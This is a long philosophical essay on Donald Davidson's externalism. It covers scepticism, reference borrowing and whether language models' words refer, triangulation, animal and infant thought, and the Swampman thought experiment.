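If the regular causes of basic beliefs fix their content, those beliefs cannot be mostly false. If fires regularly cause a belief, it is the belief that there is a fire, so there is usually a fire when someone has it. Any single belief may still be false. Davidson thinks sceptics often wrongly infer from this that all our beliefs might be false together. He points out that any one of the banknotes in his pocket may have the highest serial number, but they cannot all have it.

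Davidson had another argument against wholesale error, which did not mention causes. Suppose someone wrongly believes that she saw a mouse disappear behind a chair. To believe this, she must know roughly what mice and chairs are, and so must have many true beliefs about them. Davidson noticed that this argument still allows much of the error the sceptic describes. She might know what a mouse is and yet be wrong every time she thought she saw one. The causal argument is supposed to exclude this too, since something must regularly cause her to think that she sees a mouse, and her thought is about whatever does so.

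Interpretation alone is not enough to establish the same conclusion. An interpreter assigns beliefs to a speaker by looking at what causes them, so she will always find the speaker mostly right. But she judges by her own view of the world, and the two of them might share the same mistakes. Davidson once answered this objection by imagining an interpreter who knew everything about the world. She would use the same method and also find the speaker mostly right, and because she knew everything, she could not be mistaken. Davidson later withdrew the argument, saying that if the case could be made with an omniscient interpreter, it could be made better without one.

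Barry Stroud, whose discussion Sosa reports, distinguished two conclusions that Davidson might draw, the stronger being that nobody's beliefs could be massively false and the weaker that no interpreter could find a speaker's beliefs to be massively false. Stroud argued that interpretation supports only the weaker conclusion, since an interpreter may be wrong about what is causing the speaker's beliefs. But he thought the weaker conclusion was enough to stop the sceptic, because no one could consistently believe that her own beliefs are mostly false, just as no one can consistently believe "I believe that it is raining, and it is not raining".

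Sosa replies that a person can still consistently think that her beliefs might have been mostly false. Even if she could not think this about any single belief, she might think it about her beliefs as a whole. He compares her to someone who lists the numbers 2, 5, 7, 3 and 8. None of those numbers could have been greater than 10, but the person could have listed a number greater than 10. Sosa seems right, and if so, facts about what interpreters must assume do not rule out massive error, and Davidson needs perceptual externalism itself to do so.

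Putnam used a similar form of externalism against a modern version of Descartes's doubt. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he supposed that all thinking creatures have always been brains in a vat, and that a computer feeds their nerves the signals that real bodies would have sent. He also supposed that the machinery came about by chance, so no one who had seen a tree could have passed the word on to the brains. When one of them thinks "There is a tree", its word cannot refer to real trees, because it has never had any causal contact with them. At most the word refers to something in the computer-made appearances, or to whatever in the computer produces them. The same goes for "vat", so if the brains thought "We are brains in a vat", they would be thinking something false, because they are not in a vat in their sense of the word. Davidson similarly held that such brains' thoughts are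 about whatever regularly causes their experiences, and that if nothing does, their thoughts have no content to be mistaken about.

But a sceptic still has several replies. Sosa imagines a man whose brain came under the wireless control of demonic scientists a few hours ago, while he was asleep. His words have kept the meanings they acquired during his years among real things, so when he seems to see his bedroom this morning, he has false beliefs about a bedroom. The brains in Putnam's vat avoid error only because they have always been in it. Someone may be able to conclude from Davidson's argument that the world has contained trees and bedrooms, but not that she is looking at one now.

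Sosa reports that Thomas Nagel saw a more radical option for the sceptic, which is to doubt whether one is capable of meaningful thought. A brain whose experiences had no regular causes would seem to itself to be thinking but would not be thinking anything. A sceptic could ask how any of us can tell that we are not like that brain. Taking this doubt seriously creates a major difficulty for the sceptic, because she would also have to doubt that she had raised it.

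Davidson and Burge disagreed about how well externalism answers skepticism. Burge wrote that externalism together with our knowledge of our own thoughts provides "no easy argument against skepticism". Davidson replied that knowledge of our own thoughts was irrelevant, and that anyone who accepts perceptual externalism has an easy argument against doubting the senses wholesale. He at first suggested that reflecting on the nature of belief gives a person a reason to trust her beliefs. He came to think this was a mistake, because it seemed to limit knowledge to people with the correct philosophy. He later held that everyone is justified in relying on perception, whether or not they know why.

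Sosa worries that this kind of justification is too generous if it extends to all beliefs, since astrologers would then have as much of it as astronomers. Davidson can limit it to perceptual beliefs, the only ones whose content comes directly from their causes. But perceptual externalism then implies only that most of our beliefs about things like fires, mice and the moon are true. The argument gives much less support to beliefs about the planets' influence on our lives.

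### Words for things a speaker has never met

Most people can think about many things they have never perceived. A blind person can learn the word "moon", and most English speakers who know the word "guanaco" have never been near one. Davidson discusses someone who knows from books what a guanaco looks like and would recognise one, though no guanaco has yet prompted her to say "That's a guanaco". In a harder case, someone knows that guanacos and llamas are different animals but regularly says "That's a guanaco" when she sees a llama. Davidson denies that her word means *llama*, as it would if the regular cause always settled the content. He says that the content of the belief in both cases depends on the person's other words and concepts, such as "animal", "camel" and "domesticated".

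These other words may depend on further words, but Davidson holds that this dependence has to end in direct contact with things. Otherwise a speaker could use all her words in the proper relations to one another without any of them being about anything. This is plausible, but it is unclear whose contact he means. He usually writes as though each speaker needs some of her own. One could instead hold that a speaker only needs to belong to a community in which somebody has had it.

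Saul Kripke's account of names, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), makes the second idea attractive. On his account, someone names a thing, perhaps at a baptism, and other people then pick up the name from one another. A speaker at the end of this chain refers to the thing at its beginning, even if she knows almost nothing about it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a student called Luke. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a single sentence, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. If Luke now texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His word is connected to Peano through the sentence he read and earlier uses of the name. His only substantial belief about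 Peano can't make that connection, because it fits Gödel instead.

Kripke added the condition that the person who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, she is using the same sound to refer to something else.

Luke's case shows that a speaker can borrow the reference of a word without any contact with the thing or any accurate description of it. This goes further than Davidson's guanaco example, in which the person relies heavily on other concepts. But Luke's case does not show that a speaker could borrow the reference of all her words. Luke has met people and read books, and he has presumably seen somebody prove something. Inferring that all his words could be borrowed because any one of them could be repeats the sceptic's mistake about the banknotes. A speaker might still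 be able to borrow the reference of every word, but that claim would need a separate argument.

### Machines that have only words

Putnam had considered a speaker of this kind in 1981. He imagined a machine with no sense organs that could converse well enough to pass for a human. It could talk about apples, but it would not recognise one. If someone connected two such machines, they would go on chatting even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam concluded that the machine's word "apple" does not refer to apples. He granted an indirect link, since the machine's programmers have seen apples, but he thought it much too weak to secure reference.

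Davidson came to a similar conclusion in *Turing's Test* (1990). The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed that a computer can think if its typed answers leave a questioner unable to tell it from a person. Davidson objected that a thinking computer must mean something by its answers, and that the questioner cannot find out whether it does. To interpret the answers, she would need to see what in their shared world prompts them. Davidson accepted relying on outward evidence, but he thought the test hides too much of it. He also held that a thing can mean something only if it has a history of dealing with objects and with other speakers. This stronger claim again raises the question of whether the interpreter's evidence is part of what makes content what it is. Neither claim rules out thinking machines, and Davidson said elsewhere that an artificial object could think once it had acquired the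 right kind of history.

Language models have since given the case practical importance. Engineers train them to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, and many models have had no other input. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this need not prevent a model's words from referring. If ants happened to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, the marks would not be about Peano. The same sentence in a message from Luke is about Peano, because Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model also gets the name from such people. The words in its input have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has any access to those things. So the important question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, which Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled.

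They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to use it as other people would. They expect most of us to agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. If so, a speaker can borrow nearly all of her words, and Davidson was wrong to require each speaker to have direct contact with things. But our verdict may depend on assuming that Izzy, as a human being, has feelings and wants. When he writes "Get me out of here!" we suppose that he wants to get out. If we cannot assume any of this about a machine, it is harder to say whether the machine can refer to Peano.

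Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that models lack the intentions that borrowing requires. They appeal to Kripke's condition and to ambiguity. When a person says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that a model cannot settle this, partly because it encodes the letters of "bat" as the same string of numbers for both. In their view, we only pretend that a model's sentences mean something, as we might with the ants' marks, and the pretence is useful because it often leads us to true beliefs.

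The point about encoding is weaker than it looks, because a model's encoding of a word depends on context. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model starts with one string of numbers for each word or fragment, then repeatedly adjusts it to fit the surrounding text. By the later stages of processing, "bat" in a sentence about caves and "bat" in a sentence about cricket can have quite different encodings. So something other than intentions could separate the two uses, though this doesn't show that the model intends anything. Millière and Buckner also describe two ways to do without Kripke's condition. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design serves in place of an intention, because engineers build the model to continue the patterns of use in its training text. Pepp (2025) thinks people can pass on a name's reference merely by repeating the name,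 without intending to. The aardvark case is a problem only for someone who changes a name's use, so it gives no strong reason to require a special intention from someone who keeps using the name as before.

Even if a model's words inherit their reference, its internal states may not be about the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that for an internal state to be about something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and training or evolution must have selected the state because it carries that information. (The second condition comes from teleosemantics, which defines content by function.) They think text can supply the information, because people write about things they have seen and done, and later training can supply the selection, when engineers reward a model for accurate answers. Accuracy depends on the world, so this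 training will tend to preserve states that track the world. The effect may be limited, since trainers can reward only what seems accurate to them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that what matters is the link between a representation and the thing it represents, but holds that the problem is still unsolved.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks that both sides rely on too simple a picture of reference, in which each word is hooked onto one thing. We judge that other people are referring to Paris because they can tell it from other places, accept corrections and carry on a conversation about it. Rhee calls such a pattern a referential profile, and suggests that training on text gives models a derivative version of it. Davidson would have liked much of this, since he also thought that no belief has its content in isolation and that we find out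 what others mean from what they do in public. But he would have wanted the pattern to include responses to Paris itself, or at least to some of the things through which the speaker understands what a city is.

A model trained only on text therefore fails Davidson's condition if each speaker needs her own direct contact with things, but it may well meet Kripke's if borrowed contact is enough. The arguments about learning somewhat favour Davidson, because they describe how people acquire their first words. But they do not rule out other kinds of speaker, and Izzy is some reason to think another kind is possible. Newer machines may not have to rely on borrowed contact. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots that engineers train on images, bodily states and movements together with language. In their view, attaching a body to a finished language model would add nothing by itself, but these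 robots' internal states may develop because they help the robots act successfully on things around them. An interpreter could also watch what prompts such a robot to use a word, which Davidson said Turing's questioner could not do.

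## Why Davidson thinks content also needs a second person

When Anna looks across a field and comes to believe that there is a cow, the cow is only one cause of her belief. Light travelled from the cow to her eyes and set off nerve impulses there. Further back, a farmer bred the cow, and billions of years earlier the universe began. Perceptual externalism alone does not settle which of these regular causes determines what she believes, so it does not explain why her belief is about the cow rather than the light or the farmer. Davidson came to think that no fact about Anna alone could settle this, and that she needs a second person who responds both to the cow and to her.

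### Too many causes, and no room for mistakes

Davidson set out the idea in *Externalisms*, a paper he gave at a 1996 conference. Kotatko, Pagin and Segal put it first in a volume of the conference papers. Burge had written that the "normal" cause of a perceptual belief determines its content. Davidson replied that the normal cause could be "anything from the stimulation of nerve endings to the original big bang".

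Elsewhere Davidson described the cause as uncertain in both distance and width. Distance is how far back along the chain of causes we should look, and width is how much of the cause, or which aspect of it, counts. Even if Anna's belief is about something in the field, it could be about the cow, the cow's colour, or any large animal.

Burge thought that if we chose a cause between the cow and the belief, such as the light striking the eye, our description of the belief's content would become hopelessly complicated. Davidson asked for whom it would be complicated. The patterns of light that reach us from cows all have something in common, though we can describe it only by calling them the patterns that cows produce. The description is complicated for people because they find it easy to group cows together and hard to group patterns of light.

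Davidson also complained that Burge had not explained error. Suppose Anna says "cow" when she sees a convincing model of one. She may have made a mistake, or her concept may cover models too. Her disposition to say "cow" when she sees either a cow or a model does not settle which. A disposition is just a tendency to respond in a certain way, and cannot itself be correct or incorrect. To mistake a model for a cow, Anna must have the concept of a cow, and Davidson wanted to know what having that concept involves beyond the disposition.

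### Quine's nerve endings

Quine proposed tying the meaning of a basic sentence to patterns of stimulation at a speaker's nerve endings, which he called the sentence's "stimulus meaning". This would settle the question about distance. Philosophers call a cause at the body's surface proximal and a cause out in the world distal.

Davidson admitted that if we had to pick a single stimulus for a dog's response by looking at the dog alone, the proximal cause would be the best choice. A dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings will also salivate if something else makes the air vibrate in the same way, or stimulates the same nerves. And the bell makes it salivate only when nothing interrupts the causal chain between them.

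He objected that Quine's own account of translation did not fit this choice. According to Quine, a translator should match sentences that have the same stimulus meaning for two speakers. But no translator knows which of a foreign speaker's nerves are firing, or even which of his own are. Like Davidson's radical interpreter, he has to go by what he and the speaker can both see. Davidson therefore chose the distal object from the start, although at first he did not have a good reason for it. He used to say that the content of a basic sentence was its "common cause", meaning whatever was common to the occasions when one speaker accepted it. Quine asked him in conversation which common cause he meant, and Davidson later acknowledged that he had not yet appreciated the importance of other people.

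### Building the triangle

Davidson begins with a single creature, a dog that salivates when a bell rings. We say that the dog responds to the bell because we find one ring similar to another and one bout of salivation similar to another. These similarities come naturally to us, but appealing to them means using our own way of classifying things to decide what the dog is responding to. Davidson thinks that without us, nothing favours the bell over the vibrating air. He stresses that, for a creature considered entirely by itself, the question of what it is responding to has no answer, so the problem is not that we lack knowledge.

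Davidson then adds a second creature that reacts to the same things. An observer who sees a lioness chasing a gazelle assumes that she is responding to the gazelle, partly because it has caught his own attention. If another lioness joins the hunt, the observer can compare what the two do at the same times and places, and look for a cause that they share. Both see the gazelle, but they do not share the light entering their eyes or the events in their brains, so the choice of cause now depends less on what interests the observer.

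A second creature also makes error possible. Davidson imagines a crowd of people who mutter "cow" whenever cows are present. Someone puts a fake cow among the real ones, and everybody falls silent except for one person, who goes on saying "cow". We can't yet call this a mistake, because his disposition may just be different from theirs.

The last step is for each creature to connect the other's reactions with the things that both perceive. Suppose A says "cow" when there are cows about, and B says "vache". B comes to expect a cow when A says "cow", and A comes to expect one when B says "vache". If A says "cow" and B can see only a model, B's expectation fails. The creatures can then notice for themselves when their reactions agree or diverge, which only an observer could do before. The lionesses reach this stage when they work together to corner the gazelle, each watching how the other responds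 as the gazelle changes direction. Davidson called it triangulation when two creatures react to the same thing and to each other's reactions to it.

Davidson thought triangulation was necessary for thought but not sufficient, so he did not conclude that lionesses have beliefs. Some monkeys give different calls for eagles, snakes and lions, and monkeys that hear a call take the right kind of cover even if they have not seen the predator. An African bird leads people to beehives, corrects their course, and shares the honey after the people break open the hive. Davidson saw no reason to suppose that the bird has any idea of a false belief or a failed intention.

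He says the missing element is language. Two creatures can use the triangle to form judgements about the world only if they can tell each other what they take to be so. Ludwig (2011) points out in *Triangulation Triangulated* that Davidson first used the word "triangulation" in 1982, as an analogy with surveying. A person fixed to one spot could tell an object's direction but not its distance. Someone who can move can sight the object from each end of a line of known length and work out the distance. Davidson thought that language provides the corresponding line between two people, and that without it neither could have the idea of how things really are.

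### Why agreeing with other people is not enough

Kripke had also brought other people into an account of meaning, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He argued that a person's past uses of a word are compatible with many rules for using it in future. Someone who has applied "green" only to green things might have meant "grue", which is true of things examined before some future date if they are green, and of everything else if it is blue. The problem is to say what would make the person's next use of the word correct or incorrect. Kripke found an answer in Wittgenstein, although he did not clearly endorse it. Roughly, a speaker means what other people mean by a word if the speaker goes on using it as they do or would.

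Davidson agreed that error requires other people but did not think that agreement with them could explain it. All the sunflowers in a field turn towards the sun together, yet none is following a rule, and one that turned the other way would not have misapplied a concept. If other people punish a speaker for departing from their usage, she may learn that they dislike what she did, but this does not give her the idea that it was incorrect. A child who says "table" exactly when adults do has acquired their habit, but to have the concept of a table, the child must also understand that "That's a table" can be false even when someone says it.

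A question from Warren Goldfarb helped Davidson find a further gap in Kripke's answer. If we can't say what makes a speaker's new use of a word relevantly like her old ones, we can't say what makes it relevantly like her neighbour's either. Davidson had also argued against Burge that people can communicate without sharing a usage. If there were only two speakers in the world, and one spoke only Sherpa and the other only English, they could still learn to understand each other. Davidson's mother had kept a record of how he talked at the age of three, and although nobody else in the family spoke that way, he and his mother had no trouble communicating.

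Davidson's own account may do no better, since two creatures that have learned to expect things from each other still only have dispositions, though more complicated ones. Davidson replied that he wanted to show how there could be such a thing as being right, not to say which creature is right when they differ. He thought this required creatures that can notice their own differences. Even so, the triangle by itself doesn't explain how a creature gets from a failed expectation to the idea of a mistake, and Davidson thought we probably can't explain this.

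### Does the triangle pick out one cause?

Two people's similar reactions may have more than one common cause. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, describes two people sitting on a sofa and watching television. Their similar reactions are caused by the light just in front of the screen, but also by the screen, the signal in the cable, whatever is happening at the place on the news, and ultimately the big bang. Davidson had suggested that the cause that determines content is the nearest one both people share. Here that would be the light, but the viewers are unlikely to be thinking about light.

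It may also be possible to settle whether a creature is reacting to an object around it or to the stimulation of its own senses without a second creature. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, defends Davidson's overall conclusion but thinks we can correctly describe a solitary creature as reacting to features of its surroundings. Ludwig explains how such a creature could triangulate with itself by looking at a table, turning away, looking again, walking round it and touching it. The table is present on all these occasions, while the patterns on the creature's eyes and skin change.

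Burge defended this kind of view more systematically in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book's second part mainly criticises Davidson, Quine, P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans. Burge argues that perception already represents things in the world in many animals that have no language and no idea of objectivity. He relies on what psychologists call perceptual constancies. As a bird flies towards a branch, the image of the branch on its retina grows, but its visual system still registers a branch of the same size. It is hard to interpret a state as being about the retinal image if the state stays the same while the image changes.

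Davidson knew about perceptual constancies, and wrote that people are born able to recognise shapes from many angles and colours in changing light. He could say that scientists group the bird's retinal images together only because they already think in terms of branches. But the bird has to land on the branch, whoever is watching, so its own needs also favour the distant object. Burge seems to be right that the distance of the perceived object can be settled without a second creature. This does not mean that birds have beliefs, since Burge distinguishes perceptual states from propositional attitudes, and Davidson's denial concerned only propositional attitudes.

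The question about width is harder. Nothing so far determines whether the bird's state represents the branch as a branch or just as something solid of a certain size. Adding another animal doesn't help much, because the things the lionesses could both be responding to (a gazelle, an animal, a meal, a moving shape) are all in the same place. Verheggen thinks this is the serious problem, and that only speakers can solve it. Two people can disagree about whether a model counts as a cow, and work out which things the word should cover. If Verheggen is right, triangulation without language does nothing to fix content, although Davidson thought it at least fixed the distance.

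### Could someone think alone?

Davidson denied that a Robinson Crusoe who had never communicated with anyone could speak a language. Montminy identifies two reasons Davidson had for denying him thoughts as well. One is that nothing would determine what Crusoe was reacting to, though the points about distance have already weakened this reason. The other is that Crusoe could not acquire the concept of objective truth, which Davidson believed every thinker must have.

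He illustrated this requirement with a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. If the man is surprised, in Davidson's sense, and not merely startled, he realises that what he believed was false. Davidson claimed that anyone who has beliefs must be open to surprises of this kind, and so must have some idea of a world independent of what anyone believes. He then needed to show that people can get this idea only by communicating. "I confess I do not know how to show this," he wrote, adding that he had no idea how else they could get it.

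Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, tries to supply the missing argument. If causes do not come already sorted into kinds, a thinker must decide which of them are alike. She must also be able to distinguish what seems alike to her from what is alike, or any decision would be as good as another. In an example of Verheggen's that Ludwig quotes, a woman who has always lived alone goes to what seems to be the bush where she used to find blackberries, and finds none. She could conclude that the berries have gone or that this is a different bush. Whichever she concludes will seem right to her, and nobody else is there to object. If two people disagree about the bush, neither can settle the matter just by saying so.

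Ludwig replies that wrong decisions have consequences. If the woman decides that her bush is round the next bend, she may walk there and find nothing to eat. Two people who differ about the bush count as disagreeing only if they already have the idea that one of them is wrong. If we allow them this idea from the start, we should allow it to the woman too, and she can then use it to correct herself. Companions can also agree on the wrong bush, so having two opinions does not guarantee that either is objective.

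He develops the point with a story about Robin, who comes into existence by a freak accident on a desert island and behaves exactly as a stranded English speaker would. She seems to look for food and complain about missing berries, and she arranges rocks on the beach to spell "HELP". Suppose her behaviour also fits some bizarre interpretation, and we conclude from this that she has no definite thoughts. Now suppose a man called Friday has appeared in the same way on the other side of the island, and his behaviour also fits a similarly bizarre interpretation. When the two meet and argue about blackberries, the ordinary interpretations of them fit together, but so do the bizarre ones. So if Robin alone has no definite thoughts, the pair have none either.

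Verheggen answers that Ludwig is asking what a detached observer could work out, whereas nobody can interpret either Robin or the pair without joining in the conversation. On her view, we can understand how speakers fix what they mean only from within such exchanges. This may be true, but it makes it hard to conclude that Robin has no thoughts, because if Verheggen is right, a detached description of two speakers would fail to reveal their thoughts too.

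Ludwig suggests a more modest position, that a thinker must be able to speak to others and interpret them but need not ever have done so. Robin meets this condition, because she would start talking as soon as someone landed on the island. This position would preserve most of what Davidson wanted, including the claim that thought requires language, but he would have to give up the claim that thought requires an actual second person.

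### Is it circular to require language?

Davidson says that creatures in a triangle need language before they can think, but anything that has a language can already think. He called his answer "unhelpful" for this reason. It doesn't explain how to build a thinker out of parts that don't think, but he offered only a necessary condition and did not expect anyone to define thought in terms that don't already involve it. Verheggen accepts that the account is circular but denies that this makes it empty. Similarly, we can hardly explain buying without mentioning selling, yet it is informative to learn that nobody can buy anything alone.

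In Davidson's account, a child's first words begin as conditioned responses. The first examples give a word its meaning for the child, so the child cannot yet get it wrong, even if the teacher has pointed to a fake cow. Later the child can wonder whether something really is a cow. Davidson thought we have words for describing mindless things and for describing thinkers, but none that suit the stages in between.

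The role of the other person creates a more troublesome circularity. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), objects that a child can learn from someone else that the world is independent of the child's own point of view only by treating that person as part of the world. The child would then already have the idea that the other person is supposed to provide. Davidson's best reply is that the child comes to understand other people and the world at the same time. That is possible, but it means that triangulation does not explain where the idea of objectivity comes from.

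Ludwig finds another circle in the assumptions behind the argument. Davidson assumes that facts we can specify independently of a person's thoughts determine what that person thinks. Someone could deny this and hold that having thoughts with content is a basic feature of people that nothing else determines. Davidson defends his assumption by claiming that there are no undiscoverable facts about meaning, and he extends this claim to thought because he holds that thought requires language. But his argument that thought requires language already relies on the assumption. Verheggen responds that philosophers should not give up too soon on explaining what content consists in. This is a good reason to look for an explanation, but it does not show that one exists.

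### Infants and animals

Dogs and babies are a more familiar test of whether thought needs language. Roskies sets out Davidson's main argument about them as follows.

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.
4. So a creature that has any propositional attitudes has a language.

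Roskies argues that "concept of belief" can mean several things, and that the evidence counts against premise 2 or premise 3 whichever meaning is used.

In the most demanding sense, a creature with the concept can tell that someone else has a false belief. Children usually pass the standard test for this at about four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs, so premise 2 looks false. Some psychologists think the standard test is too hard for younger children because it depends on their command of language. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested fifteen-month-old infants without using words. The infants watched someone hide a toy, which then moved to another place without her seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached for the toy's new place than when she reached for the old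 one, as though they expected her to act on a false belief. If that is the right explanation, premise 3 is false. Roskies adds that the infants may have had only a forerunner of the concept, and that unpublished work by Susan Carey raises doubts about how to interpret some experiments of this kind.

Davidson's remarks about surprise better fit a less demanding meaning, on which a creature has the concept if it grasps that things may not be as it takes them to be. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if they saw one toy than if they saw two. They responded similarly to other small additions and subtractions. Researchers have used the same method with monkeys, which also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. Roskies concludes that infants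 and monkeys can be surprised, and therefore that surprise does not depend on language.

A third meaning, between these two, requires a creature to be able to attribute mental states to others. Brian Hare and colleagues reported in 2000 that a low-ranking chimpanzee will approach food near a dominant chimpanzee only if the dominant one can't see it. Later studies suggest that chimpanzees can tell whether others know something, though perhaps not whether they have a false belief about it.

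Davidson has a reply to the experiments with toys. He distinguished being surprised from being startled, and an infant may look longer because the scene does not match what it expected, without thinking that it had been wrong. Roskies herself suggests that the infant might just compare a mental image with what it sees and trust its eyes. A thermostat also registers a mismatch, and nobody thinks that it has discovered an error. So Wynn's results do not prove that infants have the concept of belief. But this reply creates a problem for Davidson, who introduced surprise as a sign that a creature has this concept. Surprise is no use as a sign if we can identify it only by first deciding whether the creature has the concept.

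Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, thinks that critics have misread Davidson. On her interpretation, he meant only that we can never confirm that creatures without language have thoughts, not that they have none. Suppose that Fido, whose owner is the President of the United States, wags his tail when his owner comes home. We can explain the wagging by saying that Fido believes his owner is home, or that he believes the President is home, and nothing he does will show which is right. Similarly, young vervet monkeys sometimes give the wrong alarm call, and adults seem to correct them. We cannot tell whether the adults have recognised a mistake or whether the adults and the young are just adjusting their behaviour. Davidson compared toilet training a child to repairing a bathtub so that it doesn't overflow, since neither the child nor the bathtub acquires a concept as a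 result.

Some of what Davidson wrote supports Couto. Discussing monkeys that give warning cries, he said, "I am not arguing that they don't have intentions or beliefs." But in *The Emergence of Thought*, he wrote that dogs do not seem to him to have beliefs or other propositional attitudes. He also insisted that without a second creature there is no answer to what a creature is responding to, which is a stronger claim than saying that nobody could discover the answer. Couto's version is therefore weaker than the view Davidson usually expressed, but easier to defend, because it is compatible with all the experiments that Roskies describes.

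Couto herself raises a difficulty for this argument. Davidson held that even a speaker's words always allow more than one interpretation. If this uncertainty prevents us from confirming that Fido thinks, it should also prevent us from confirming that other people do. Couto once answered that the uncertainty is smaller when a creature can speak, but she now rejects this answer because some uncertainty would always remain. Her earlier answer seems better. We can ask a person whether she knows that the man at the door is the President. Her reply may still be open to interpretation, but it rules out many possibilities that we cannot rule out for Fido.

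## Swampman: a physical duplicate with no past

Davidson imagined a creature, Swampman, who talks fluently about philosophy but, in Davidson's opinion, has no thoughts. He told the story in March 1986, in his presidential address to a division of the American Philosophical Association, and published it the next year in *Knowing One's Own Mind*.

Davidson imagines that he is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. Nobody can tell the replica, Swampman, from Davidson. It leaves the swamp, greets his friends in English and moves into his house, where it "seems to write articles on radical interpretation".

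Davidson still thinks the two differ. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends or know their names, because he has never met them, and he can't remember Davidson's house. He can't mean what Davidson means by "house", since he didn't learn the word in a way that would give it that meaning, or any other. Davidson does not see how Swampman can mean anything by the sounds he makes or have any thoughts. He adds in a footnote that he is not suggesting that an object created by accident or design could never think. Swampman "simply needs time in which to acquire a causal history".

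The same footnote credits Stephen Stich with a very similar example. The Brains Blog's *Swampman* mentions another by Christopher Boorse, also from the 1970s. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes one from her own 1984 book, in which stray molecules happen to form your exact double. Like Davidson, she concluded that the double would have no beliefs or hopes, but her reason was that it has no ancestors, while his was that Swampman hasn't learned what he would need to.

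### From no memories to no thoughts

Oscar and Twin Oscar both have thoughts, but their thoughts differ because they have dealt with different liquids. Swampman has not dealt with anything. He lives among the same friends and under the same moon as Davidson did, so if he and Davidson differ mentally, only the past can explain the difference.

Some of Davidson's conclusions follow from what words like "remember" mean. Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, explains them with Roderick Chisholm's idea of a property "rooted" in the past, which nothing can have unless it existed earlier. In the first minute of their existence, nobody can take a second holiday at Foz do Iguaçu, remember a house or recognise a friend.

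An internalist can accept all this. People with false memories don't remember the events, but they do have thoughts about them. The internalist will say that Swampman likewise falsely believes he has lived in the house for years. Davidson writes that Swampman "seems to" recognise people, but he can only mean that it seems so to onlookers, because if it seemed so to Swampman, he would have a thought, which Davidson denies.

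Davidson's conclusion that Swampman has no thoughts therefore depends on his claim that all thought rests on a history of encounters with things. Externalists who make a weaker claim could say that Swampman thinks about round things and loud noises but not about Davidson's wife, since nothing in his past connects him with her. Davidson could not easily agree, because he held that no thought has its content in isolation, and Swampman has no direct connections for any of his thoughts to rest on. So if Swampman does think from the start, that is a problem for Davidson's version of externalism but not for externalism in general.

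### Talking to Swampman

Many people find it obvious that Swampman thinks. When Language Log's *Retraction Watch* discussed the story in 2023, one reader commented that Swampman clearly knows the friends' names, although he never learned them. Another replied that thoughts consist of electrical and chemical activity, which a copy of the brain's structure would not preserve. Davidson could answer that a complete physical replica would include that activity. Philosophers disagree too. The Brains Blog reports that William Lycan wanted to banish Swampman from the literature because some people find it obvious that he has thoughts and others that he doesn't.

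The blog post *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* suggests that the improbability of the case explains part of what people say about it. Swampman has lungs that need exactly the gases in the local air, and he speaks just as local people do. Everything else we know of that fits its surroundings so well does so because of evolution and learning, so we may find it hard to imagine Swampman without supplying some of the history that the story removes.

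An objection based on Davidson's own work is harder for him to dismiss than these reactions. A radical interpreter who followed Swampman about would succeed with him as well as with anyone. She would find that he says "There's the moon" when the moon is out, and that most of what he says about the things in front of him is true. Borgoni and Souza (2009) argue in *Davidson's Externalisms* that Davidson's theory of interpretation leaves no room for such a creature. Davidson had denied that there could be a language nobody could translate, arguing that recognising something as speech already means sharing many beliefs with the speaker. Swampman's speech is easy to translate, yet Davidson holds that he has no beliefs for the interpreter to share.

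Borgoni and Souza trace the conflict to two reasons Davidson gives for thinking that the mind depends on the world. The first is that outside things caused our thoughts. The second is that having a mind involves knowing a good deal about the world and other people, which an interpreter discovers whenever she makes sense of someone. They think Davidson makes the second reason depend on the first. An interpreter who finds that Swampman's words make sense will assume that he learned them in the usual way, and nothing in the ordinary practice of interpretation requires her to check.

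Other critics see the same conflict. According to *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* (2019), Lepore and Ludwig distinguish synchronic from diachronic externalism. On the synchronic kind, content depends on the thinker's present surroundings and dispositions to respond to them. On the diachronic kind, it also depends on the past. They think radical interpretation supports the synchronic kind, while Swampman presupposes the diachronic kind. Davidson could add a requirement about history, but they think he would have to justify it separately, and the interpreter's point of view would then no longer be basic. In *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012), Goldberg thinks the problem is even deeper, because he finds in Davidson two incompatible accounts of how meaning depends on people's responses to words.

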